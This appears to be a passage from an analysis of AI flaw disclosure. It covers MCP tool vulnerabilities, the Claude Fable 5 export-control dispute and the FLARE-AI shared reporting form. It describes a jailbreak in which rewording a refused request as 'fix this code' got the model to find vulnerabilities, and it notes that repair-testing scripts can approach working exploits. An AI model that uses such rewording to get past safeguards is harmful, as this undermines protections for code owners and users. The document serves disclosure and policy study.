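A conventional patch can also take a long time to reach users. The security firm Alt Security found this when it examined software built on MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and handed to an independent foundation in December 2025. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported the firm's findings in Newsweek on 25 November. The researchers did not break into Anthropic's systems, despite the headline, and they attributed the flaws mainly to how other developers had used the standard.

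In one experiment, the researchers got past authentication checks in an Amazon Web Services tool and carried out unauthorised operations in a test cloud account. Amazon confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, thanked the researcher Yuval Elbar and advised users to upgrade. The researchers' firm also found three flaws in a tool that gives assistants access to code repositories. Depending on the setup, these flaws could expose confidential source code and passwords. Another flaw, in an open-source platform called Ruflo, could expose private networks.

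Alt Security said that developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities it had publicly identified. It had privately disclosed dozens more, many of which still had no fix. Little can be inferred from the five about how quickly developers respond, because a careful finder waits for a fix before publishing. It is also unclear how long the other developers had had to respond, and some may have received their reports only weeks earlier. Alt Security used its own AI testing tool for the work and benefits from attention to the problem.

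Even so, the firm's speed is a good reason to worry about the unrepaired flaws. After people did the initial research, the team turned to AI, and Elbar said the accelerated search took three days. Somebody else with a similar tool could presumably find many of the same flaws. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it shortened its deadlines. A shorter deadline would help only if developers could keep up, and the firm's co-founder, Noa Hen, told Matthews that businesses receive so many warnings that they "can't fix it all". Because MCP tools often run on customers' own machines, the Amazon repair protects only those who install it.

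### Three words and an export ban

The parties in the Claude Fable 5 case could not agree on whether there was a flaw to fix. Anthropic had sent the report by Amazon's researchers to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. Moussouris describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models some open-source code with known vulnerabilities and some new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers wrote "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

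Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same request to look for vulnerabilities in stolen code, because a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it. A script that tests a repair can also be close to a working attack, because it has to try to exploit the vulnerability to see whether it is gone.

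Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to CNAS, while the administration called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". These descriptions cover how widely the technique worked and who reported it, but not how much harm an attacker could do with it. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The controls barred all foreign nationals from the model, which would have included Anthropic's own noncitizen employees.

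Almost nobody in the public argument had read the paper containing the evidence, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, and she acknowledged that her colleagues had not seen the paper. Their main argument was that GPT-5.5 and several other models could already review code similarly. They didn't need the paper to know that, but without it they couldn't compare Fable 5's results with those of the other models.

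CNAS proposes that the US government judge such reports on four questions: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The Amazon technique would probably score low to middling on the first two, but it would score high on the last, at least once the three words were in the news. The parties would still have disagreed about the danger of what it unlocked, but they could have tested this by giving the same code to other models.

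A shared scale would also need an agreed way to combine the answers. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak zero if it adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. CNAS lists its four factors without weighting them, so an official could reasonably use them to grade the same jailbreak higher because anyone could copy it.

Better measurement might not have prevented the ban, since there was also political hostility. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made matters worse. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were behind the controls. But with an agreed scale and a neutral body to apply it, Anthropic would not have had to choose its own expert.

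Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was about half right, because Anthropic's new filter nearly always stopped the technique but also sent more harmless coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day.

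### One report for several recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposed three changes to get flaw reports to everyone who needs them. Finders would use a standard report and follow common rules of engagement. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass reports to all the organisations that a flaw might affect.

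In *FLARE-AI*, several of the same people try to build the report and the infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security coordinators and incident databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The longest form had 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that these channels existed, and some companies had two or three email addresses for different kinds of flaw. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media.

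Suppose Ines suspects that her calendar invitation would also fool assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Together, the companies' security forms have 17 or 18 required fields, and each company asks for somewhat different information. The FLARE-AI form has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them required. Ines first enters what kind of problem she is reporting, and her answers determine which other questions appear. The finished report identifies the system, describes the flaw and its likely effects, and explains how to reproduce it, in a format that other organisations' software can read.

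Ines then chooses who receives the report. She can send it to several developers, coordinators and public registries at once, or download it and handle everything herself. She should say which of the assistants she has tested.

Longpre and colleagues developed the form between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Asking follow-up questions only where they apply is a sensible way to meet both needs. Child safety experts warned that a tester could break the law by attaching a sexual image of a child as evidence. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this, and FLARE-AI includes some.

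These trials are good evidence about whether people can fill in the form, but much weaker evidence about whether companies will fix flaws sooner. The companies notified about Inception all had the same information, and the only printed reply disputed that it was a serious vulnerability. Wider sharing also gives more people a working attack, and if the details leak, users are exposed until their company fixes the flaw. For dangerous jailbreaks, the full report should go only to developers and a coordinator, with a summary for the public registries.

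Anthropic helped develop FLARE-AI, but a member of its jailbreak programme would need the company's consent to use FLARE-AI to send a finding to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could solve this by adding a clause to the programme's agreement that lets testers notify other affected developers in confidence.
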